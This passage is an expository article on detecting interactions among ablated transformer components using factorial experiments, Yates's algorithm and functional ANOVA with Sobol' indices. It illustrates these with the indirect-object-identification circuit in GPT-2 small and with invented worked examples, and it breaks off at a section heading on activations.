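# Factorial experiments and functional ANOVA for interactions among ablated neural network components

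## What an ablation measures and why single ablations may not add up

An ablation experiment on a neural network replaces the output of an internal part and records how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, rely on ablations to find out which parts a behaviour depends on. They usually ablate one part at a time, but the joint effect of ablating several parts often differs from the sum of their separate effects, and single ablations can't reveal this difference. Researchers can study these interactions with two established statistical methods by treating each ablated part as a factor. A factorial experiment runs combinations of several factors, so that an experimenter can compare the effect of one factor at different settings of the others. Functional ANOVA (analysis of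 variance applied to a function) writes a function of several variables as a constant plus a term for each variable, each pair of variables and so on.

### Components, the residual stream and the logit difference

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately: a head, an MLP layer, or a learned feature (a direction in the network's internal activity found by a separate training procedure).

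Components affect one another through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all previous layers. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and heads in the same layer do this in parallel. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a linear map turn the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token.

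Researchers usually measure a behaviour with a single number, the difference between two logits. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric to the alternatives they compare. It ignores components that raise both names equally, and it is roughly linear in the residual stream, so a component that pushes one unit in Mary's favour raises the metric by about one unit regardless of what the other components do. Probability is less suitable because the same two extra units of logit can raise it by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. One weakness of the logit difference is that it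 can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise.

### What replaces the output

An ablation replaces a component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on one other prompt, the donor prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, and zero ablation removes that offset along with the information of interest. The three methods can therefore remove different amounts of signal from the same component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats them as uncalibrated doses of one intervention.

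Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another. The choice of source run determines which information changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the type of question. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language and may not affect the recall of the fact.

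Patching can go in two directions, both using a pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is similar but changes a detail that matters, such as which name occurs twice. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces a component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt, to see whether the behaviour degrades. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores a component's clean output, to see whether the behaviour recovers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe denoising as three runs: a clean run that stores the activations, a corrupted run for the baseline, and a patched run that repeats the corrupted one with a single component restored. Noising is the same operation as resample ablation, and is now the default way to score components, according to Vaidvanathan,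 Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The two directions estimate different causal quantities and can rank the same heads differently.

### The IOI circuit

Much of the evidence on joint ablation comes from one paper on one model, GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads across 12 layers and is tiny by present standards. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed how this model performs the IOI task. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The paper attributed most of this performance to a circuit, a subset of components that together carry out the task, consisting of 26 heads in seven groups. The circuit remains the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside a model, largely because Wang and colleagues built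 it by hand and ablated whole groups of heads in the process.

They read the circuit as a short procedure that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Duplicate Token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first (draw information from its position), and mark the name as a repeat. Induction heads also mark the repeat, but less directly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random text. When a token A recurs, the head attends to the token that followed A the first time and raises that token's logit. It depends on a Previous Token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. In the IOI circuit, the output of the Induction heads mainly indicates the position of the first "John".

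Four S-Inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover heads attend less to "John". The three Name Movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in the paper's layer.head numbering, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two Negative Name Mover heads write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging prevents large losses when the model's prediction is wrong. The last group, eight Backup Name Mover heads, was a surprise, and how they were found is directly relevant to whether the effects of ablations add up.

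Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero ablation had given noisy results. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information that a name occurs twice.

### One component at a time

Let an ablation pattern A be a set of components, and let Y(A) be the average logit difference when exactly the components in A are ablated in the same forward pass. Y(∅) is the intact model's average logit difference. The effect of ablating component i alone is Y({i}) − Y(∅), which is negative when the ablation hurts performance.

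The standard workflow computes this effect for every component, ranks the results, and keeps the components with large effects for closer study. This takes relatively little compute, since GPT-2 small needs only 144 ablated runs over the prompt set, whereas its heads form 10,296 pairs and 2^144 ablation patterns. The approach also scales to large surveys. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers at various points in training. They cautioned that each ablation measures the marginal effect of removing one head from an otherwise whole model, so if two heads do similar work, each may mask the other's importance.

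The IOI circuit supports this caution. Zhang and Nanda patched its heads one at a time, in the denoising direction, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three Name Movers, the heads that write the answer, with each of two methods of corrupting the prompt. They concluded that finding the others takes manual inspection and path patching, a finer technique that changes a component's output only along chosen routes through the model.

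### Two heads and a missing 1.7

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and an experimenter runs it with all four combinations of the heads intact or ablated. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Change from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | 0 |
| Head A only | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Head B only | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Both | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The separate drops sum to 0.3 logits, but the joint drop is 2.0, so 1.7 logits of the joint drop appear in neither single ablation. A researcher who ranks heads by their single effects and discards every head below half a logit would discard two heads that together account for two thirds of the model's performance.

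Ablating head B does 0.1 of damage when head A is intact and 1.8 when A is ablated. Ablating A does 0.2 of damage when B is intact and 1.9 when B is ablated. The damage from ablating either head is therefore 1.7 greater when the other is also ablated.

It may seem odd that this can happen at all in an architecture built on addition. If every component's output went straight to the logits through a fixed linear map, and no component took its input from another, then ablations would add exactly. Write hᵢ for what component i contributes to the logit difference and rᵢ for what its replacement contributes. Every pattern would satisfy

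Y(A) = Y(∅) + Σ (rᵢ − hᵢ), summed over the components i in A,

and single ablations would be all that anyone needed. Real transformers break both assumptions. Later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream, and they do so non-linearly. The final normalisation also divides the stream by a measure of its own size, so the weight of one component's vector depends on what all the others have added. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, puts the matter well. The stream is a sum, but an intervention at one layer changes every later term in the sum, and the additive form gives no handle on how. By the same standard, the note adds, a network without any residual connections would count as linear too.

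Redundancy is the easiest way to get a table like the one above. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that decides whether a sentence is in French. Replacing any one word with an English word doesn't change the classification, but replacing all of them does. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they ablated all three Name Movers at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model then showed other heads writing the correct name to the output, and they called the eight strongest that belonged to no other group the Backup Name Movers.

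Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured the joint effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57, and ablating the three Name Movers lowered it by 0.28. Ablating the Name Movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The pattern also appears in Llama-3.1-8B, which has about sixty times as many parameters as GPT-2. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating one induction head in that model barely changed its performance on pattern-recognition tasks, but ablating more than three effectively removed its ability to do them.

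The drop from ablating two heads together can also be smaller than the sum of their separate drops. This happens when one head only passes on information that the other supplies, because ablating either one already stops that information from getting through. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs that join an S-Inhibition head to a Duplicate Token, Previous Token or Induction head. In every pair, ablating each head had less effect once the other was ablated.

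A missing 1.7 is not enough to identify its cause, and for the backup heads the cause is disputed. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to tolerate damage through dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Gong and colleagues describe dormant parts that become active when the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues reject the idea that backups switch on. They argue that a "backup" is a counterweight that is always active. In the intact model it opposes an upstream signal in proportion to the signal's strength, and an upstream ablation only removes that opposition. They tested ten heads in the IOI circuit. Seven followed the straight line that this account predicts, and all seven were counterweights.

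The label "backup" also fits some of these heads better than others. Wang and colleagues identified four of the eight backups as close copies of the Name Movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are ablated. By contrast, ablating head 10.2, which was not among the four, lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 when the Name Movers are already ablated.

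A ranking of single ablations could not have settled such points. As MacLeod and colleagues put it, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0". Their low-compute check is to ablate a group of heads together and compare the result with the sum of the single effects. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists, but not which heads it involves. A match doesn't rule out interactions, because several may cancel.

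For two heads, the check gives 1.0 − 2.8 − 2.9 + 3.0 = −1.7, which is a standard contrast in factorial experiments. There are several ways to interpret it. One could attribute the 1.7 discrepancy to head A, to head B, to both equally (by averaging each head's effect over the two states of the other, as a main effect does), or to the pair as a separate term. One could also measure effects relative to the intact model or to the fully ablated one. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million ablation patterns, and a similar discrepancy can arise in every pair, triple and larger set of heads.

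## Ablations as factors in a two-level experiment

About a century ago, agricultural statisticians found discrepancies like the missing 1.7 when two fertilisers together raised a crop's yield by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. They responded by growing the crop under every combination of the fertilisers. *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) calls this design factorial. A full two-level factorial experiment on k components therefore runs the model under all 2^k ablation patterns, four for two heads and eight for three.

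The vocabulary of factorial experiments applies to ablations with little change. The middle column below describes a pea trial that Yates (1935) used in *Complex Experiments* to introduce the simplest case.

| Term | Pea trial | Ablation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | Nitrogen; potash | Head A; head B |
| Level | Absent or applied | Intact or ablated |
| Run | One combination, such as nitrogen without potash | One ablation pattern, such as A ablated and B intact |
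| Response | Yield | Logit difference |
| Experimental unit | A plot of land | A prompt |

The invented two-head table in the previous section is a complete 2^2 experiment, with each response averaged over the prompts.

### The case against one factor at a time

Yates worked at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station where Ronald Fisher had built up the statistics department. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) called the usual advice to ask Nature one question at a time wholly mistaken. He wrote that Nature, if asked a single question, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed".

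Yates illustrated the argument with a newly introduced crop, such as sugar beet in England. One experimenter looks for the best variety while another looks for the best fertiliser. The fertiliser experimenter has to plant some variety, and after three years the other may announce that a different variety is much better. The fertiliser experimenter will probably say that the fertiliser results still hold, since varieties tend to respond alike, but has no experimental proof of this. The same criticism applies to the variety trials, which all used one level of fertiliser. Growing every variety at every level of fertiliser would have shown whether the effect of fertiliser depends on the variety.

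In the pea trial, the six plots with neither fertiliser yielded 317.3 pounds in total. Nitrogen alone raised that total by 47.8 pounds, but on plots that also had potash it added only 19.6. An experimenter who had tested nitrogen only alongside potash would have thought its effect trivial, which Yates called "a seriously erroneous judgment" if the interaction was real. (It was not statistically significant in this trial.)

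The standard ablation sweep is a one-factor-at-a-time experiment that ablates each component while leaving all the others intact. Ablating a Name Mover while its backups are intact is like testing nitrogen fertilizer only on plots that have potash. The measured effect is correct for that setting but may poorly predict the effect in any other.

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) includes a historical review that traces two more arguments Fisher and Yates made for factorial experiments. One was that a conclusion has a "wider inductive basis" if the experimenter varied the other factors while reaching it. This holds for ablations too. The other was that factorial trials are efficient. Every plot contributes to every comparison, so answering two questions takes about as many plots as answering one.

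The efficiency argument mostly doesn't apply to ablations. It assumes that plots vary so much that each comparison needs many of them anyway. A forward pass gives the same result every time, so k + 1 runs per prompt are enough to measure all k single effects, whereas the full factorial takes 2^k. The extra runs are worthwhile only if the experimenter wants to know about interactions, or about how a component behaves when others are missing.

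### Main effects, interactions and three ways to scale them

Yates defined the main effect of a factor as its average effect over all settings of the other factors, weighted equally. Ablating head A has an effect of −0.2 when B is intact and −1.9 when B is ablated, so A's main effect is −1.05. The corresponding effects for head B are −0.1 and −1.8, so its main effect is −0.95. The interaction is half the difference between a factor's two effects, which is (−1.9 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.85 for head A and the same for head B.

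Each of these quantities is a contrast: a sum in which half the responses have a plus sign and half a minus sign, divided by a constant. A simple code generates the signs. Let xᵢ be +1 when component i is ablated and −1 when it is intact. Then one can write the responses to all 2^k patterns as

Y(A) = Σ β_S x_S, summed over all subsets S of the k components,

where x_S is the product of the codes of the components in S, and x_S is 1 for the empty set. Each coefficient is an average of signed responses:

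β_S = (1/2^k) Σ x_S Y(A), summed over all 2^k patterns A.

For the two heads this gives

Y = 2.425 − 0.525 x_A − 0.475 x_B − 0.425 x_A x_B.

Setting both codes to −1 gives the intact model's 3.0, and setting both to +1 gives 1.0. The formula has as many coefficients as there are patterns, so it fits every run exactly, whatever the network computes, without assuming that effects add. Measuring interactions as departures from a sum is still a choice, however, and Yates stressed that the additive law in his definitions was "provisionally imposed by the statistician".

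Moving a component from intact to ablated changes its code by two units, so its main effect is 2β. Yates's interaction for a set S of components is likewise 2β_S, whatever the size of the set. For a pair, the four-run contrast, averaged over the settings of all the other components, is 4β_S. Many analysts instead code intact as 0 and ablated as 1 in a regression, which gives different coefficients from the same four runs.

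| Convention | Head A | Head B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient β, codes −1 and +1 | −0.525 | −0.475 | −0.425 |
| Yates's effect, 2β | −1.05 | −0.95 | −0.85 |
| Regression on codes 0 and 1, with a product term | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Regression on codes 0 and 1, without a product term | −1.05 | −0.95 | none |

The last two rows are easy to misread because adding the product term to a 0/1 regression changes what the other coefficients estimate, as Walwyn and colleagues show algebraically. Head A's coefficient goes from −1.05, its main effect, to −0.2, its effect when B is intact. With −1 and +1 codes, it would have stayed at −0.525.

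Yates added the factor of one half after he had presented the paper. He explained that it gives main effects and interactions equal precision and lets one recover the difference between any two runs by adding and subtracting them. For instance, the effect of ablating A alone is its main effect minus the interaction, or −1.05 + 0.85 = −0.2. A 1958 draft of the US National Bureau of Standards' *Manual on Experimental Statistics for Ordnance Engineers* applies the half inconsistently. It defines the two-factor interaction in words as the full difference, which would be −1.7 here, but its computing instructions produce −0.85. Printing the contrast avoids this ambiguity. Printing the codes also helps, because coding intact as +1 reverses the sign of every main effect and three-way interaction but leaves pair interactions unchanged.

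### Which number is the effect of head A?

Removing head A has an effect of −0.2 if the rest of the model is intact and −1.9 if head B is already gone. The main effect, −1.05, is the expected effect if head B is equally likely to be intact or removed. Each value is a correct measure of head A's effect under its own condition. The main effect is more useful than the effect in the intact model for finding components that matter but have a substitute, since a researcher who ranked components by main effect would not discard head A.

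Statisticians argued about this choice in 1935. Walwyn and colleagues recount that Jerzy Neyman thought experimenters wanted simple effects, his term for the effect of a factor at one fixed setting of the others. A factorial trial estimates simple effects less precisely because it uses only some of its plots for each. Neyman also worried that experimenters could fail to detect an interaction and so rely on main effects when they shouldn't. Yates replied that nobody had claimed simple and main effects were identical, and that only a factorial experiment can detect an interaction. He later criticized experimenters who vary one factor and guess the levels of the rest.

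A factor's simple effect and main effect can have opposite signs. Walwyn and colleagues re-analyse a trial in which smokers received text messages meant to strengthen their capability to quit, their opportunity to quit, both or neither. A month later, 41% of the smokers who received neither set of messages had stopped smoking, compared with 43% of those who received either set alone and 31% of those who received both. The capability messages therefore had a simple effect of +2 percentage points when sent alone and −12 when sent with the opportunity messages, which average to a main effect of −5. For a health service that plans to send only the capability messages, the relevant effect is the +2.

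Neyman's worry about precision matters little for ablations, because an analyst who has run every ablation pattern on a set of prompts can compute each simple effect on those prompts exactly. I think a different objection is more serious.

 

Main effects suit a trial whose range of treatments matches the range found in practice, a condition that Walwyn and colleagues take from Brittain and Wittes's 1989 work on clinical trials. A pea trial can meet this condition because farmers grow peas both with and without potash. Ablation experiments generally don't, because nobody deploys a language model with half its heads ablated. In a full factorial on the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, only one of the 67 million patterns is the intact model, and the average pattern ablates 13 heads, so the main effects would mostly describe a badly damaged network. An analyst can reduce this problem by testing fewer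 components, reporting single-ablation effects alongside main effects, or giving the patterns unequal weights, which functional ANOVA allows.

### Yates's algorithm for three heads

With three components, each main effect is the average of four simple effects, and each pair's interaction is an average over the two states of the third component. The three-way interaction is half the difference between a pair's interaction with the third component ablated and with it intact. Yates's algorithm computes all these effects at once.

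Suppose that a third head, C, supplies information that heads A and B write to the output. The four runs with C intact are the same as before, and the other four are also invented. Following the procedure in the National Bureau of Standards manual, we list the responses in the order shown below and take them in consecutive pairs. We write the sums of the pairs in the top half of a new column and the differences (second minus first) in the bottom half. We then repeat this on each new column, for k passes in total.

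| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Term | Yates's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 14.6 | Total | – |
| A | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 | −2.6 | A | −0.65 |
| B | 2.9 | 2.6 | −2.1 | −2.2 | B | −0.55 |
| A, B | 1.0 | 2.3 | −0.5 | −1.8 | AB | −0.45 |
| C | 1.4 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −4.8 | C | −1.20 |
| A, C | 1.2 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 1.6 | AC | 0.40 |
| B, C | 1.3 | −0.2 | −1.7 | 1.6 | BC | 0.40 |
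| A, B, C | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1.6 | ABC | 0.40 |

Dividing the third pass by 2^(k−1), here 4, gives Yates's effects, and dividing it by 2^k gives the coefficients β. The bottom half of pass 1 holds the four simple effects of head A. The last two entries of pass 2 are the four-run contrasts of A and B, which are −1.7 when C is intact and −0.1 when C is ablated. The second contrast is close to zero because heads A and B write little when C is ablated, so they can hardly substitute for each other.

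Including head C changed the main effect of A from −1.05 to −0.65, although the original four responses stayed the same. A main effect depends on which other components are in the experiment, so main effects from studies with different components are not directly comparable. The single-ablation effect of A is −0.2 in both cases.

The example also shows how interactions can cancel. The three single effects sum to −1.9 and ablating all three heads has an effect of −2.0, so the joint effect differs from the sum by only −0.1. This difference is the sum of a contrast of −1.7 for A and B with C intact, contrasts of zero for the other two pairs, and a three-way contrast of +1.6.

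Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measure interaction by this same mismatch. They varied the output format, persona and urgency of coding prompts at three levels each and ran all 27 combinations. For one combination on GPT-4o-mini, the pass rate was 12.2 percentage points lower than the separate effects predicted. They call this mismatch a three-way interaction, and they call the separate effects, measured in isolation, main effects. In Yates's terms, the separate effects are simple effects, and the mismatch mixes pair interactions with the three-way interaction. The result is good evidence that the constraints' effects don't add, but the mismatch alone can't show whether the interaction involves two of the constraints or all three.

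Yates's algorithm makes k passes of 2^k additions or subtractions each, for a total of k × 2^k operations, compared with roughly 4^k for computing each contrast separately. For 20 components, that is about 21 million operations instead of a trillion. Cooley and Tukey, in *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*, credit Yates's method as a forerunner of their fast Fourier transform. Rockmore (1999) describes it as a fast way to compute the Hadamard and Walsh transforms, which are other names for the calculation that yields β. The forward passes take much more compute than this arithmetic, so experimenters turn to designs that use only a fraction of the ablation patterns.

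### Prompts as experimental units

So far each response has been an average over prompts. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, start from the individual unit instead. Every unit i has a potential outcome Yᵢ(z) for each of the 2^k treatment combinations z, whether or not anyone observes it. With N units, these outcomes fill a table of N rows and 2^k columns. A factorial effect for one unit is

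τᵢ = (1/2^(k−1)) Σ g(z) Yᵢ(z), summed over all combinations z,

where g(z) is +1 for half of the combinations and −1 for the other half. For the interaction of two heads, g is +1 when neither or both are ablated and −1 when only one is. The effect for the population is the average of τᵢ over the units. This defines the target of the experiment directly from the outcomes, without first assuming a regression model.

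In a field trial most of the table stays empty, because a plot can receive only one combination of fertilisers in a season. Nobody can observe τᵢ for any plot, so the experimenter has to assign treatments at random and estimate the average τᵢ. Dasgupta and colleagues derive the sampling variance of that estimate. One of its terms is the variance of τᵢ between plots, which the experimenter can't estimate from the trial's data.

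An ablation experiment can fill the whole table because the model can run each prompt under every pattern. Differences between prompts then cancel in each comparison between patterns. Much of Yates's paper concerns ways to cope with uneven soil, which are unnecessary for comparing patterns on a fixed set of prompts. Yates expected factorial designs to be "even more fruitful" where the material was more homogeneous than farmland. Standard errors address the remaining uncertainty about how well the chosen prompts represent others.

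A full table also shows how an effect varies between prompts. An average four-run contrast of −1.7 could come from −1.7 on every prompt, or from −5.1 on a third of them and zero on the rest. The second case would suggest that the two heads back each other up only for some kinds of sentence. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the median or other quantiles of the unit-level effects can be better targets than the mean. An ablation experiment can compute these quantiles directly.

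Their notation relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts. One is that a unit's outcome doesn't depend on the treatments of other units. Separate forward passes through a model with fixed weights satisfy this. In mean ablation, the replacement value comes from other prompts, so the analyst should fix that reference set before starting.

The other part, that a treatment has no hidden versions, is harder for ablations to satisfy. A field can simply lack potash, but an analyst who ablates head A must choose what replaces its output. Zero, mean and resample ablation use different replacements, and under resample ablation every donor prompt gives a different version of the treatment. A prompt then has as many outcomes for a single ablation pattern as there are donors. To make Yᵢ(z) well defined, the analyst must either assign each prompt a donor in advance or define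 the outcome as an average over a stated set of donors.

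## Functional ANOVA and what its terms mean

Functional ANOVA keeps the main effects and interactions of a factorial experiment but lets the analyst choose how much weight each ablation pattern gets. It also works for continuous variables and variables with many levels, so the same formulas apply to a network's activations and to the switches that turn its components off.

The analysis of variance began with Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 study of how potato varieties respond to manure. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, extended Fisher's decomposition from tables to functions while studying the variance of U-statistics, which average one function over every selection of a few observations from a sample. Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 while working on numerical integration. According to Owen (2012), in *Variance components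 and generalized Sobol' indices*, Hoeffding decomposed the function directly, whereas Sobol' expanded it into simple functions and grouped them by the subset of variables each depends on. Stone developed a version for dependent variables in 1994, and Hooker applied the method to machine-learning models in 2004 and 2007. Owen's papers related Sobol's measures to classical experimental design.

### Averaging and subtracting

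*Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) illustrates functional ANOVA with a made-up table of potato yields for three fertilisers and four varieties. The overall mean is 123.0 kg. Yields with the first fertiliser average 13.0 kg below that mean, and yields of the first variety average 1.1 kg below it. Adding these two effects to the mean predicts 108.9 kg for that combination. The yield in the table is 109.0 kg, so the interaction for that cell is 0.1 kg.

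Functional ANOVA does the same with a function f of independent variables u₁, …, u_k. Write E for an average over their distribution. The constant term is E[f], and the term for a set S of variables is

f_S = E[f | u_S] − Σ f_T, summed over all smaller subsets T of S, including the empty one.

In words, hold the variables in S fixed, average over all the others, and subtract every term that belongs to a smaller subset. For two variables this gives

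μ = E[f]
f₁ = E[f | u₁] − μ
f₂ = E[f | u₂] − μ
f₁₂ = f − μ − f₁ − f₂.

The four terms add up to f exactly, because f₁₂ is whatever the others leave over.

Each term except μ averages to zero over any variable it depends on. The average of f₁ = E[f | u₁] − μ over u₁ is μ − μ = 0. Averaging f₁₂ = f − μ − f₁ − f₂ over u₁ with u₂ fixed turns f into E[f | u₂] and f₁ into zero, and leaves μ and f₂ unchanged. The result is E[f | u₂] − μ − f₂, which is zero by the definition of f₂. The same argument works with the variables swapped.

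The terms are therefore orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero. Since u₁ and u₂ are independent, the average of f₁f₂ is the average of f₁ times the average of f₂, which is zero. With u₁ fixed, f₁ is constant and f₁₂ averages to zero over u₂, so f₁f₁₂ also averages to zero. The same argument applies to f₂f₁₂ with u₂ fixed.

The variance of f is the average of (f − μ)² = (f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂)². Expanding the square produces three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products average to zero. This leaves

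σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁₂²,

where each term on the right is the variance of one ANOVA term. With k variables, the variance splits in the same way into 2^k − 1 parts.

Both steps rely on independence, and correlated variables need another construction, such as the generalized Wick decomposition. For independent variables, the decomposition is also unique. Owen (2018) notes in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* that no other set of terms adds up to f such that each term averages to zero over each variable it involves. This gives a way to recognise ANOVA terms without computing averages.

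### Switches as the variables

In ANOVA over ablation patterns, each variable zᵢ is 1 if component i is ablated and 0 if it is intact. Suppose each component is ablated with probability p, independently of the others. The prompts and replacement values stay fixed, so only the pattern varies.

With p = 1/2, the codes −1 and +1 from the factorial analysis are equally likely, so each code averages to zero. Every product β_S x_S then averages to zero over each component in S, so by uniqueness it is the ANOVA term for S. Its variance is β_S², because x_S is always −1 or +1 and its square is 1. For the invented pair of heads whose joint ablation lowered the output by 1.7 logits more than the sum of the single ablations' effects, the variances are 0.525² = 0.276 for head A, 0.475² = 0.226 for head B and 0.425² = 0.181 for the pair. The pair's share of the total variance is 26.5%.

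For other values of p, start from the same four runs written with 0/1 switches:

Y = 3.0 − 0.2 z_A − 0.1 z_B − 1.7 z_A z_B.

Subtracting p from each switch makes it average to zero. Rewriting Y in terms of these centred switches gives

f_A = (−0.2 − 1.7p)(z_A − p)
f_B = (−0.1 − 1.7p)(z_B − p)
f_AB = −1.7 (z_A − p)(z_B − p).

The first bracket in f_A is the expected effect of ablating head A when head B is ablated with probability p. It equals −0.2 when p = 0 (the simple effect in the intact model), −1.05 when p = 1/2 (Yates's main effect), and −1.9 when p = 1 (the effect with B already ablated). Neyman and Yates's disagreement over which effect to report is thus a disagreement over which p to use.

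Each centred switch has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of a main-effect term is proportional to p(1 − p) and that of a pair term to its square. The shares of variance therefore change a great deal with p.

| Ablation probability p | Head A | Head B | Pair | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.7% | 15.3% | 32.0% | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 29.1% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 40.4% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.68 |
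| 0.9 | 50.6% | 45.0% | 4.4% | 0.53 |

The four-run contrast is −1.7 in every row, yet the pair's share ranges from 4.4% to 55.4%. When p is very small, the heads are hardly ever ablated together. When p is large, each head usually has no backup, so most of the variance comes from the heads' large separate effects. A variance share therefore means little unless p is reported with it.

A small p keeps the analysis close to the model people use. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, p = 0.05 ablates 1.3 heads on average and gives the intact model 26% of the weight. But large joint ablations almost never occur. Any particular five heads are all ablated in about three patterns out of ten million, so an analyst who samples patterns at random would learn nothing about their five-way interaction.

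A large p has the opposite problem, because it destroys the mechanisms that need many intact components. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) prove in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that if each input is zeroed with probability p, a product of k inputs shrinks on average to (1 − p)^k of its original value. They argue that dropout therefore discourages networks from learning high-order interactions. The same arithmetic applies to random zero ablation, so at p = 1/2 a product of four activations averages a sixteenth of its intact value.

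### Sobol' indices

With many components, there are too many terms to read one by one. Each Sobol' index adds up the variances of related terms, and the indices differ in which terms they include. For the three-head example in the previous section, at p = 1/2, the variances are 0.106 for A, 0.076 for B, 0.360 for C, 0.051 for AB, and 0.040 each for AC, BC and ABC, for a total of 0.712. The table gives three indices for the set {A, B}.

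| Index of {A, B} | Terms included | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | A, B and AB | 0.232 | 32.6% |
| Total | All terms that involve A or B | 0.352 | 49.4% |
| Superset | AB and ABC | 0.091 | 12.7% |

The closed index is the variance of E[Y | z_A, z_B]. It measures how much of the variation in Y an analyst could predict from the settings of heads A and B alone. The total index adds their interactions with head C. The total index of A and B and the closed index of the remaining components, here 0.360 for C, always sum to the full variance. Hooker used the superset index to measure how much a model would lose if one dropped every interaction that contains a given set.

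Owen points out that one can estimate Sobol' indices without computing the individual terms. The total index of a set is half the average squared change in Y when one redraws the variables in that set and holds the rest fixed. Redrawing a single switch changes its setting with probability 2p(1 − p), so a single component's total index is p(1 − p) times its average squared effect. Head A's effects in the four settings of heads B and C are −0.2, −1.9, −0.2 and −0.3, and their mean square is 0.945. With p = 1/2, head A's total index is a quarter of that, 0.236, which is 33% of the variance, while its main-effect term accounts for only 15%.

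This makes the total index a good screening measure for ablations. Unlike a single ablation with no effect, a total index of zero shows that the component doesn't matter in any pattern with positive probability. The index squares each effect before averaging, so helpful effects in some patterns can't cancel harmful effects in others. In practice, an estimated index is only approximately zero, and a small p can give little weight to the patterns in which a backup matters.

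The mean dimension is the sum of the total indices of all single components, divided by the variance. It equals the average size of the sets S, weighted by their shares of the variance. It is 1 for an additive function and k for a pure k-way interaction. For the three heads, it is 1.30. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, measured it for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. For the inputs to the network's final layer, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.0. They conclude that the network mostly uses pixels one, two or three at a time, and that interactions among a hundred or more pixels can't account for much of the variance. The analysis assumes that pixels are independent, but the pixels of real digits are correlated.

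### Activations as the variables

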